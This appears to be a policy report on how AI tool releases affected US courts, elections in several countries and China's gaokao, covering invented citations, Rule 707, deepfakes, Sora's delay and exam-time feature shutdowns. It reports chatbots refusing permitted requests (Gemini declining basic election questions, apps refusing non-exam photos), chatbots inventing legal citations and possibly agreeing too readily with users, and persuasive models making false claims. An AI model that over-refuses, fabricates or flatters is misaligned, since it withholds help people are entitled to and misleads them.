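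Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. Among complaints written without a standard form, those with strong signs of AI cited more law, a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words versus 4.4 for the others. But judges dismissed 61% of them, versus 54% of the others. Plaintiffs rarely won a judgment in either group (6.4% and 8.4%), and the first rate is based on only 47 judgments, so the difference means little.

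The two sets of results are compatible because Cohen-Sasson compared complaints with each other, while Shah and Levy compared time periods. Both studies cover only cases that have ended, so they overrepresent quick dismissals relative to cases that survive and take years.

Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons polished complaints might do worse. A chatbot can supply citations more easily than the specific facts a judge needs. Easier drafting may lead people to file weaker claims. A chatbot may also agree too readily that its user has been wronged. The study can't show which reason matters most.

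Almost 80% of the plaintiffs with AI-like complaints were appearing for the first time in the sample, compared with 70% of the others, so habitual litigants didn't file most of these complaints. Cohen-Sasson argues that being heard has value even for people who lose. That seems right, but it is a smaller benefit than winning compensation, and providing it may harm other litigants if the courts do slow down.

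### The quick response to invented citations

Judges reacted within months to one problem chatbots created. In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca, filed a brief in New York that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them $5,000 in June, less than seven months after ChatGPT's launch. By then, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas had already ordered lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote.

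Courts could move this quickly because they needed no new law. An existing rule already made lawyers responsible for the legal claims they sign, and a federal judge can set requirements for their own courtroom without asking a committee. The disadvantage is that practice varies from court to court. Shah and Levy write that most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI. The law firm Baker Botts says the Eastern District of Virginia has no such standing orders, but still tells lawyers there to expect sanctions for "ghost citations".

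Quick action didn't solve the problem. A public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, contained more than 500 cases worldwide by November 2025. The database can't show how common such citations are, since it includes only those that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. But the problem outlasted the publicity around *Mata*. In September 2026, misuse of AI was still among the main topics at a meeting of federal judicial leaders, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

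England and Wales had a similar experience. The judiciary issued guidance on AI to judges in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's launch, and professional bodies warned lawyers about invented citations. A year and a half later, in June 2025, the High Court dealt with two cases in which lawyers had relied on fake authorities. In one, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The court concluded that guidance alone wasn't enough and warned that lawyers could face proceedings for contempt.

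### The slow progress of Rule 707

Changing the rules of evidence takes much longer. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, so a judge can examine an AI system that an expert used to reach a conclusion. But it is unclear what happens if a party offers the system's output without an expert, for example through a police officer who ran a facial recognition search and does not know how the software works.

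Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the existing rules can handle most AI evidence but agrees that this is a gap. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) explains that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability tests for expert witnesses to such output. It wouldn't affect how many people file lawsuits or whether they cite real cases, so it addresses a different problem from the growth in pro se cases. It is still a good example of how long a national court rule takes to make. Most of the dates come from the May meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules.

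| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | The committee begins studying AI evidence |
| November 2024 | A first version of Rule 707 appears |
| June 2025 | The parent committee approves a draft for publication |
| August 2025 | The public comment period opens |
| January 2026 | The committee holds two hearings |
| 16 February 2026 | The comment period closes, with more than 70 comments |
| 7 May 2026 | The committee decides not to advance the rule |
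| October 2026 | Date set for a symposium with outside experts |

The committee had received no comments when it met in early November 2025, nearly three months into the comment period. People responded to the deadline rather than the length of the period, as a software vendor might.

In its report on the May meeting, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) described the comments as mixed but helpful. Some commenters thought it was too early for a rule because there was no problem yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that AI output was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert to explain the system, or whether good test results could be enough.

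The committee rewrote the rule in response. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, normally requires an expert, and makes a party give notice before using such evidence. These changes were large enough to need another round of public comment, but the committee chose to consult technical experts first.

### Why the next steps take years

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule would not take effect for more than three years. The remaining steps take time. Under the Rules Enabling Act, which governs federal court rules, the Supreme Court must send a new rule to Congress by 1 May, and the rule can't take effect before 1 December of that year. This gives Congress seven months to block or change it.

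The judiciary's own procedures account for most of the rest. Its rules committees meet for regular business only twice a year, according to the U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees*. A draft normally stays open for comment for six months. The drafting committee, its parent committee and the Judicial Conference (the judiciary's policy-making body) must then each approve it before it goes to the Supreme Court.

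If the committee settles on a text in spring 2027, it could publish the draft that August, collect comments until February 2028 and get the remaining approvals within the judiciary by September 2028. The Supreme Court would then have until 1 May 2029 to send the rule to Congress, and the rule could take effect on 1 December 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's launch. If the committee had advanced the original draft in May 2026, the rule could have taken effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

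Even that may be optimistic, since by early November 2026 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. State courts could act separately, but Bellin notes they haven't agreed on a solution either.

To save time, the committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. A party who challenges a recording would first have to produce some evidence that it is fake. The other side would then have to show that it is more likely than not genuine. The committee is keeping the draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen said they had dealt with a deepfake issue.

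The committee wants the deepfake rule to be "ready to go without delay" if courts need it. A finished draft would save months or years of writing, but the rule would still have to go through publication, comment and approval. On the normal timetable, a rule released in spring 2027 would take effect in December 2029. A sudden wave of convincing fakes could therefore reach trials more than two years before the rule took effect, unless Congress intervened or the judiciary shortened its procedures. Until then, judges would have to rely on their existing powers to exclude evidence.

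### What a delay could have changed

A delay of a few weeks in releasing ChatGPT would have made almost no difference to the federal courts. The pro se share didn't rise in the first year, and it later grew by about 3 points a year. If ChatGPT caused all of that growth and a six-week delay had pushed it back six weeks, the share at any later date would have been about a third of a point lower. The lawyers in *Mata* might have avoided their mistake if they had known that chatbots invent cases, but warning them didn't require a delay. Even a warning would have had limited effect, since many lawyers made the same mistake after the case became famous.

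A six-month delay would have lowered the share by about 1.5 points at the end of fiscal 2025, on the same generous assumption, and the courts would have reached the actual level six months later. They could have used the time to train clerks, write plain guidance for people without lawyers or agree on a standard certificate for AI use. But they probably would not have done much of this, since the evidence committee began to study AI only in autumn 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The delay would also have made the people who gained a settlement or a hearing wait six months longer.

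A delay of several years would have given the committee enough time to make a new evidence rule, but only if it had started work without the public release that apparently prompted it. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for three years and the committee had kept to its actual timetable, the original Rule 707 would still have come two years too late. No company could count on keeping a capability from the public for that long, because open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within months. In the mathematical models, too, a defender this slow usually isn't ready in time.

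The committee could have written part of a good rule before courts saw real cases. The central idea, that machine output should be as reliable as an expert's opinion, comes from an existing rule and doesn't depend on any particular chatbot. Relevant cases also don't have to involve generative AI. In one that the committee studied, a woman had put an Apple AirTag in an envelope to find out where her missing mail was going. An appeals court accepted the tracking evidence based on her own test run, without anyone explaining how the device worked.

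Readers of the first draft found its main faults, such as the overly broad term "machine-generated", and could have done so before any release. The country's need for the rule is much harder to judge in advance, because it depends on how often parties offer unreliable AI output and whether judges already keep it out. In January, one witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) that taking extra time was worthwhile, partly because judges' experience would improve the rule. A private hold would have given the committee time for drafting but not that experience, so it would probably have ended with a better-worded rule and the same disagreement about whether to adopt it.

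## Elections: incident counts, persuasion experiments and delayed releases

Unlike a court, an election authority knows years in advance when it will be most vulnerable. Candidates have weeks to answer a false story that appears early in a campaign, but if one appears two days before the vote, people may vote before they see a reply. Authorities hardly ever rerun an election. Romania is an exception. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, citing a coordinated campaign on TikTok, and Romanians voted again five months later.

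Early voting makes polling day somewhat less important as a deadline. More than half of American voters in 2024 cast their ballots before that day, so a falsehood spread on the final weekend would have come too late to influence them.

A developer controls only when a tool first becomes available, and people who spread falsehoods can use it at any time after that. A voice cloner released in March works just as well on the last weekend of October as one released the day before. Delaying a release from August to October therefore does little to protect a November election, and it gives officials less time to learn about the tool.

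### Two fakes from the last days of a campaign

Slovakia voted on 30 September 2023. Two days earlier, a recording spread on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both denied it at once, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak law restricts campaign coverage for 48 hours before a vote, which made it harder to publicise their denials.

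Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by 18% to 23%, a large gap for one recording to explain. Nobody measured how many voters heard the recording or changed their minds because of it, though some commentators called this the first election that a deepfake had swung. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, thought the attention to AI obscured other causes, such as low trust in institutions and politicians who spread disinformation themselves.

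The other well-known case is a set of phone calls to New Hampshire residents on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. A voice that sounded like Joe Biden's told Democrats to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general estimated the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with a commercial voice cloner. The magician said it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

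Reporters and the attorney general exposed the call before the polls opened. Biden's name wasn't on the ballot, but he still won with about 64% of the vote through write-ins. Some people may have stayed home because of the call, but it clearly didn't change who won. The telephone regulator fined Kramer $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

The fakes were timed to the elections, but voice cloning had been on sale since early 2023, at least eight months before the Slovak vote and a year before the New Hampshire one. If a company had postponed a new voice cloner by a few weeks in either case, the older ones would still have been available.

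### OpenAI's delay of Sora

OpenAI's video generator Sora is the closest thing to a major AI release scheduled around an election. OpenAI showed it in February 2024 but let only safety testers and a small group of artists, designers and film-makers use it. In March, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it would come out that year, perhaps within a few months. Asked about the US election, Murati said that OpenAI wouldn't release anything that might affect elections unless the company was confident about it. OpenAI released Sora to the public on 9 December, nearly five weeks after the vote.

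OpenAI had other reasons to wait. In the same interview, Murati said Sora was much more expensive to run than the company's image generator and OpenAI wanted to bring the price down. OpenAI had also promised in February to talk to policymakers, educators and artists before making Sora widely available. On 31 October, chief product officer Kevin Weil said the delay was due to the need to perfect the model, prevent impersonation and other harms, and find more computing power. The version OpenAI released was much faster than the one it had shown in February.

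Cost and technical readiness probably explain more of the delay than the election does. If the election had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could have opened Sora on 6 November. Instead, it released Sora in December, during a series of product announcements, and demand was so high that it had to pause new sign-ups. Murati's concern could still have been sincere. OpenAI might well have delayed a finished product in October because of the election, but it seems not to have had one.

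A global release also can't avoid every election. Sora came out in the European Union at the end of February 2025, a few days after Germany's federal election, apparently by coincidence. A company that releases a product country by country could deliberately schedule a launch after a country's election.

OpenAI was more restrictive with Voice Engine, which can imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. It began testing the model with a small group of partners in late 2023 and described it publicly in March 2024, noting that the risks were especially prominent in an election year. Partners had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also advised banks to stop using voices to verify customers' identities. That advice gave institutions a specific task while the model was withheld, whereas the Sora announcement mostly showed them what was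 coming. A year later, OpenAI still hadn't released Voice Engine to the public, so the delay wasn't tied to the election date.

OpenAI launched Sora 2 with a social video app on 30 September 2025, without waiting for the elections five weeks later for the governors of Virginia and New Jersey and the mayor of New York. Access began by invitation and widened during the autumn. OpenAI blocked videos of public figures who hadn't agreed to appear, but NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, got the app to produce videos of false claims in 16 of 20 attempts. One showed an election official in Moldova destroying ballots.

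In March 2026, about seven months before the US midterms, OpenAI decided to close the app. By then, campaigns had many other video generators and used them heavily.

### Counts from the 2024 elections

Researchers who counted AI content in the 2024 elections found much less deception than many people had predicted. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of election-related AI use and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a party in Indonesia made a video of the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates (NPR, 2024). Few viewers can have thought it was real.

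For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, which found that misinformation about the 2024 US election used cheap methods such as misleading captions and crude edits about seven times as often as AI.

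The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, looked for AI content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. It found 16 cases in the British election and 11 in the other two combined. According to VICE's summary, the institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results.

The *WIRED* database contains only what reporters noticed, so it probably underrepresents private messages and local races. A count of viral items leaves out a recording sent to a few thousand voters in one district. Counts also don't measure effect, since one fake on the evening before the vote could do more damage than 50 in the spring. The low totals are good evidence that convincing fakes were not widespread, but weaker evidence that they affected no small race.

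### Much more AI in the 2026 midterms

The midterms of November 2026 are a better guide to what happens when video generators are good, cheap and widely available. The best figures cover advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project lists political ads that used AI in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), drawing on news reports, disclaimers and its staff's monitoring of television and online advertising. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the project's October update. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a higher figure from the journalism organisation Poynter.

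| Date of count | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 cycle | – | Under $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |
| After the election | – | $187 million |

All the totals are probably too low, because an advertiser can use AI without anyone noticing. Part of the rise within 2026 comes from researchers finding ads that had already run. But neither problem can explain a more than 3,000-fold increase since 2024. Even so, $187 million is less than 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for all political advertising in the cycle.

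The count includes AI ads that weren't necessarily deceptive. Some only used AI to enhance a picture, and others were openly absurd. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes attack ads with defaced Bibles and a board game containing a "Death to America" card. But some campaigns made deepfakes of their opponents, and one of the most frequent targets was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas.

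Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that after the party's heavy losses, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. Republican advertisers had paid for 81% of the AI ads in the October count.

That is weak evidence that the ads had no effect. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and it might have lost more without them. Campaigns also spend most where they expect a close race, so comparing places that had many AI ads with places that had few would be misleading. And the alternative to an AI ad is usually an ordinary attack ad, which might have worked just as well. To measure the effect of AI, someone would have to show comparable voters the same message with and without it.

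The ads may not have been meant for undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates from one mayoral campaign that such videos spread mainly among people who already support the candidate. They could raise money and attract followers without winning many votes. The Reuters Institute's earlier *Generative AI and elections* argues that voters already see so many political messages that a few more are unlikely to matter much. It expects a larger effect where voters have little other information, as is often the case in local races.

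Foreign influence operations also continued. In October, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said that legitimate outlets had published some of the stories. Chatbots have been able to write plausible news stories since at least 2022, so a new model's release date would hardly have affected this operation. Hosting the model helped because OpenAI could see what the operatives were doing.

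### Chatbots, safeguards and trust

Voters can also get wrong information by asking a chatbot how to vote. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a meeting of researchers held just before the midterms. In one audit, for most questions about when, where and how to vote, chatbots and Google's AI summaries were right about 92% to 95% of the time, and they did worse in Spanish than in English. A Pew survey found that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the election. If each of them asked one such question, about one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer. Releasing a more accurate model before the election could reduce that number, which is a reason not to hold back every new model until the polls close.

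Developers mostly responded to the midterms with safeguards and monitoring rather than by changing release dates. *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) reports that several set up election war rooms, as social media companies had done in earlier elections. A war room is a team that watches for abuse around polling day and tries to stop it quickly. It can act only on the company's own services, but the company does not have to predict months ahead which model will cause trouble.

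The safeguards had gaps. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about voting machines and mass fraud. But most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves, and some still generated deceptive election pictures.

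Bode and Groome describe a sizeable gap in communication between AI companies and election officials, many of whom lacked useful tools or the skills and time to use them. This was nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, so the officials' main problem can't have been that AI had arrived too recently. Early access to new models might help them, but only if they also have training and a contact at the company who responds to them.

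Some of the damage may build up between elections. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' worry that voters will start to doubt genuine footage as well as believe fakes. Holding a model back until after polling day would do almost nothing to prevent this loss of trust, because it would be gradual.

### Persuasion experiments

Two large studies published in December 2025 measured whether talking to an AI changes political opinions, which incident counts can't measure. In the *Nature* study, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues asked people to rate their support for candidates on a 100-point scale, then had them talk to a chatbot that argued for one side.

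About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans took part in an experiment on chatbot persuasion. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect researchers had measured for video ads in the previous two presidential elections. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The effects were much larger among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. There, people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points.

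The other study, by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than personalising the message. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

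Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that holding back frontier models would do little to prevent AI persuasion. With special training, a small open-weight model that can run on an ordinary computer became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. Anyone able to do this training could prepare a persuasive model for an election without waiting for a frontier release.

In the study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after the conversation. A conversation on the eve of the vote should therefore influence it more than twice as much as one a month earlier. However, a voter who talks to a chatbot every week could be persuaded repeatedly.

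People can move on a 100-point scale without changing their vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for the opponent. The researchers also recruited people to have these conversations, but few voters would choose to argue with a chatbot about a candidate they dislike. In a real campaign, the other side responds and can use chatbots too.

As a rough calculation, suppose a quarter of the 8% who used chatbots for election information in 2026 had a persuasive conversation, every chatbot favoured the same candidate, and 4% of these people switched their vote as a result. That would be 0.08% of voters, which would change the margin by 0.16 percentage points. The assumptions are generous, since Bode and Groome report that people asked chatbots for facts much more often than for advice on whom to support. Such a shift would go unnoticed in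 most races, but it could decide an extremely close one, like Florida in 2000, where the margin was under 0.01%.

### Rules with their own calendars

The authorities responded most quickly to the fake Biden call. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the call, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls in the United States, ruled that a voice made with AI counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law. Callers therefore need the recipient's consent whenever they would need it for other artificial voices. As with invented citations in court, an existing law made the quick response possible. But the ruling covers only telephone calls, so it wouldn't have applied to a recording on Facebook like the Slovak one.

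Eight days later, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary accord against deceptive AI in that year's elections. The signatories included OpenAI, which had shown Sora the day before, and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. They promised to assess their models' risks, develop ways to label and detect AI content, respond to deceptive material on their platforms and educate the public. They didn't promise to avoid releasing new models just before a vote. The accord also had no penalties, so it is hard to say how much it changed what the companies did.

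State legislatures went further and tied legal restrictions to election dates. PolitiFact counted sixteen states that passed laws on AI in elections before the 2024 vote, many of them requiring labels on synthetic media published close to an election. The period covered varies by state. A 2019 Texas law bans deceptive deepfake videos within 30 days of an election, Michigan requires a label within 90 days, and a 2024 California law covers 120 days.

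These laws restrict what people publish near an election rather than the release of tools. In one respect this fits the problem better than delaying releases, because most deceptive content comes from tools that are already available. But it conflicts with the constitutional protection of political speech.

Courts can quickly block laws against deceptive election content, as happened in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's law on 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the election, and it took effect at once. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued the same day. On 2 October, after the law had been in force for 15 days, a federal judge blocked most of it because it restricted too much legitimate speech, including satire. In August 2025, the judge struck it down, along with a companion law that required large platforms to remove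 or label deceptive content. The companion law failed because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

Labeling laws have spread further. By October 2026, 30 states required some kind of disclaimer on political ads that use AI, according to Greenwood, but there was still no federal requirement. Only 27% of the AI ads in the October count carried a disclaimer. Some of the others ran in states without such a law or used AI in ways the law didn't cover, so the figure doesn't measure how many advertisers broke the rules. Full compliance might not help much. A researcher told Jackson (2026) that voters typically don't notice the labels, and recommended that legislators target deception regardless of how it is produced.

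### What Sora's delay can show

Sora wasn't publicly available during the 2024 campaign, but people who wanted to make a short fake clip could use several other AI video generators. Luma released Dream Machine in June 2024, and Runway opened Gen-3 Alpha to the public in July. The Chinese company Kuaishou offered Kling. Two weeks before the election, the start-up Genmo released Mochi 1, an open-weight generator. Sora may have been better than these.

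Hardly any American campaign used them, as the total of under $50,000 suggests. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the media and the public. Their attitude later changed, partly because the Trump administration used AI images so routinely. The main limit on AI advertising in 2024 was therefore probably campaigns' reluctance rather than a lack of tools, and releasing Sora earlier would have done little to reduce that reluctance.

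The Knight Institute's analysis suggests the same about deception, since people could have made any of the 39 deceptive items cheaply without AI. But those items come from a year when Sora wasn't available, so they can't include fakes that people would have made only if they had Sora. We can therefore learn little from the count about the fakes that a delay prevented.

The 2026 midterms partly fill this gap. Voters saw far more AI video than in 2024, made with better tools than that year's Sora, and so far nobody has shown that it changed a result. If it didn't, releasing Sora in September 2024 would probably have changed very little either. But voters might have been easier to fool in 2024, when they had had two fewer years to get used to AI video.

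Sora's delay therefore shows that a large company can keep a product out of an election while its competitors sell similar ones, but it is no real evidence that doing so reduced harm. Delaying the first cheap, convincing voice cloner would have been more likely to make a difference, since both of the best-known late fakes used audio. But if it had been held back for a year, until after New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, it would still have been available for the presidential election that November.

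## Features switched off for exams and elections

OpenAI withheld all of Sora from the public until after the 2024 US election. A company can also keep a product running and turn off one function around a fixed date, which inconveniences other users much less. Chinese AI companies did this in June 2025 and June 2026 during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam.

For most Chinese school leavers, the gaokao is the only way to impress a university, and a bad result can mean another year of school. There were about 13.4 million candidates in 2025, according to Ding (2025), *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*. The questions are secret until a session starts, and answers are useless once the session ends, so a company only has to turn a function off for a few hours to keep it out of the exam.

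### What the apps turned off

Many Chinese students photograph a question and have a chatbot solve it. The main services all restricted this during exam hours from 7 to 10 June 2025, but in different ways. The table combines Ding's report with details from City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026).

| Service | Photo of an exam question | Other photos |
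|---|---|---|
| Kimi (Moonshot) | Refused | Refused |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Refused | Refused |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Refused | Accepted |
| Quark (Alibaba) | Refused | Accepted |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Refused | Accepted |

DeepSeek also told users that some functions were unavailable at certain hours, to keep the exam fair.

A filter that looks for exam questions leaves more of the product working than a ban on all pictures, but it still blocks some users who aren't cheating. TechSpot describes someone who told Doubao that a question had nothing to do with the exam and got the same refusal. ByteDance had no way to check the claim. A filter for the actual gaokao questions would be more precise, but the companies don't have the questions before the exam starts.

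The companies repeated the restrictions in 2026, when 12.9 million people registered for the exam, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that the apps would again block photo questions only during exam sessions and keep answering everyday questions. Homework apps for younger pupils would also restrict their answers.

*高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (伍 and 霍, 2026) describes how two journalists tested the restrictions at an exam site in Shenzhen. At 8:30 on the first morning, they sent Doubao a picture of a mock paper. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed and would return after each session. On a Huawei phone, it rejected the same picture as unsuitable. After the exam began, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused the picture. The test confirms that the restrictions were in place, but one picture is weak evidence of how easily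 a determined user could get around them, for instance by typing out the question.

### Who asked for the restrictions

It is unclear whether the government ordered any of this. None of the companies had made an official statement by the time the 2025 exam ended, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025). Doubao cited "relevant requirements", which sounds like a government instruction. But less than two weeks before the 2026 exam, Doubao's customer service told reporters it had received no official notice, and Baidu and the speech technology company iFlytek had no instructions either.

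*经广时评|科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！* (张, 林 and 张, 2026), a commentary from a broadcaster in Shandong, calls the restrictions an industry consensus, but also mentions a document from the education ministry and four other government bodies. This is probably the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which calls for ways to prevent fraud and academic misconduct involving AI. The plan doesn't mention the gaokao or tell companies to turn anything off, and it came out ten months after companies first turned features off. The ministry's security measures for the 2026 exam, described in *教育部：打击各类涉考违法犯罪活动 防范高科技舞弊* (闫, 2026), involve internet regulators and the police but don't mention chatbots. The companies may have received an informal request, or guessed that one was coming.

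The restrictions also affected people who weren't taking the exam. University students drew attention to them in 2025 because they couldn't use the apps for their own coursework. One complained on the social network Weibo that DeepSeek wouldn't accept pictures, so they had to download ChatGPT again. For most users the loss was small, since even a total of 24 hours without the functions would be less than 0.3% of the year.

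### Whether the restrictions prevented cheating

Nobody has measured how much cheating the restrictions prevented. They covered the whole country at once, which left no unaffected candidates for comparison. Other security measures changed at the same time, so if cheating fell, researchers couldn't easily tell which measure was responsible. Jiangxi, Hubei and Guangdong were among the provinces that introduced live AI monitoring of exam rooms in 2025 (Zhao, *Real-time AI surveillance targets college entrance exam cheating*, 2025). By 2026, such monitoring covered every exam room in the country (澎湃新闻, *教育部教育考试院：今年高考杜绝偏题怪题，保持总体难度稳定*, 2026).

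Candidates shouldn't have been able to use a chatbot anyway. Shan's *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (2026) says that bringing a phone, smart watch or smart glasses into the room counts as cheating even if the device is off, and that test centres use signal jammers. Some Chinese internet users therefore asked why the apps needed restrictions too. Two education researchers argue in NTU's *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025) that the restrictions were more a signal that AI should stay out of the exam than a way to close real loopholes.

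Phones still sometimes get into exam rooms. In 2021, a candidate in Hubei hid one in a thin piece of clothing and held it above his head during the security check. He photographed part of the maths paper and sent it to a homework app 46 minutes into the exam. A local official said the jammers might have failed to block 5G, according to 21英语网's *手机进考场?* (2021). The app's owner said the app gave no answer, and that its staff noticed the upload and reported it after the exam. China Daily describes a similar case from 2022, in which a candidate in Gansu posted photos of the paper in chat groups and asked for answers but didn't get any.

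In both cases, the bans and jammers failed, and only the lack of an answer stopped the candidate. Today's chatbots could provide an answer in seconds. This is the best argument for the restrictions, although two cases can't show how often the restrictions matter. If one candidate in 100,000 had smuggled in a phone and used it in 2025, that would be about 130 people, far too few to affect the national results but enough to take university places from others.

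The restrictions are probably better at stopping a candidate working alone than an organised group. 张 and colleagues worry about someone who photographs the exam paper, sends it to a helper outside, and receives answers from an AI model. The helper is unsupervised and can type the questions. If Chinese apps refuse to answer, the helper can use a foreign chatbot or a model on a home computer.

### Election limits in 2024 and 2026

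AI companies also restricted their products for the 2024 elections, but most of these limits had no start or end date. ChatGPT refused all year to make images of any real person, including candidates. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden or Tim Walz in the month before the US election.

The large number of refusals doesn't show how many deceptive images OpenAI prevented, because one person can make many requests and many of the pictures would probably have been jokes. OpenAI also didn't say how many requests got through, so we can't calculate from this count how often the safeguard failed.

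Other measures depended more on the date. From election day, ChatGPT told people who asked about results to check sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. About 2 million responses included this message that day and the next. In the month before the election, ChatGPT sent people with questions about voting to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, in around 1 million responses. We don't know how many people followed the advice.

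Google was stricter with Gemini, which in 2024 declined to answer even simple questions about elections. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found that Gemini was answering them by June 2026, although Google's default search still left out AI content on the subject. In September, Richardson (2026) announced in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google was adding polling places, registration deadlines and live results to Gemini and its AI search features.

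OpenAI made a similar change, which it describes in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

| Subject | ChatGPT in 2024 | ChatGPT for the 2026 midterms |
|---|---|---|
| How to vote | Link to an official site | Details in the answer, with official links |
| Results | Advice to check news sources | Live counts from the Associated Press |
| Election images | No pictures of candidates | Cartoon style for scenes of election interference |
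| Campaigning | No apps for campaigns or lobbying | No mass campaign messages, but campaigns may use it for tasks such as drafting and translation |

OpenAI announced the cartoon rule two weeks before the midterms. The idea is that a drawing of somebody destroying ballots is harder to pass off as evidence than a realistic picture. OpenAI's plans for 2026 no longer mention refusing pictures of candidates. Google also promised extra protections against misleading election images but didn't say what they would be. The Brennan Center's tests showed that chatbots' safeguards still had gaps in 2026.

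Companies had good reasons to refuse fewer questions. Just before an election, people need to know where to vote, so a chatbot that refuses election questions then fails them when demand is highest. Since chatbots usually get such questions right, refusing them all would have blocked many more correct answers than wrong ones. Bernard also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss some political topics against a model when they test it for bias.

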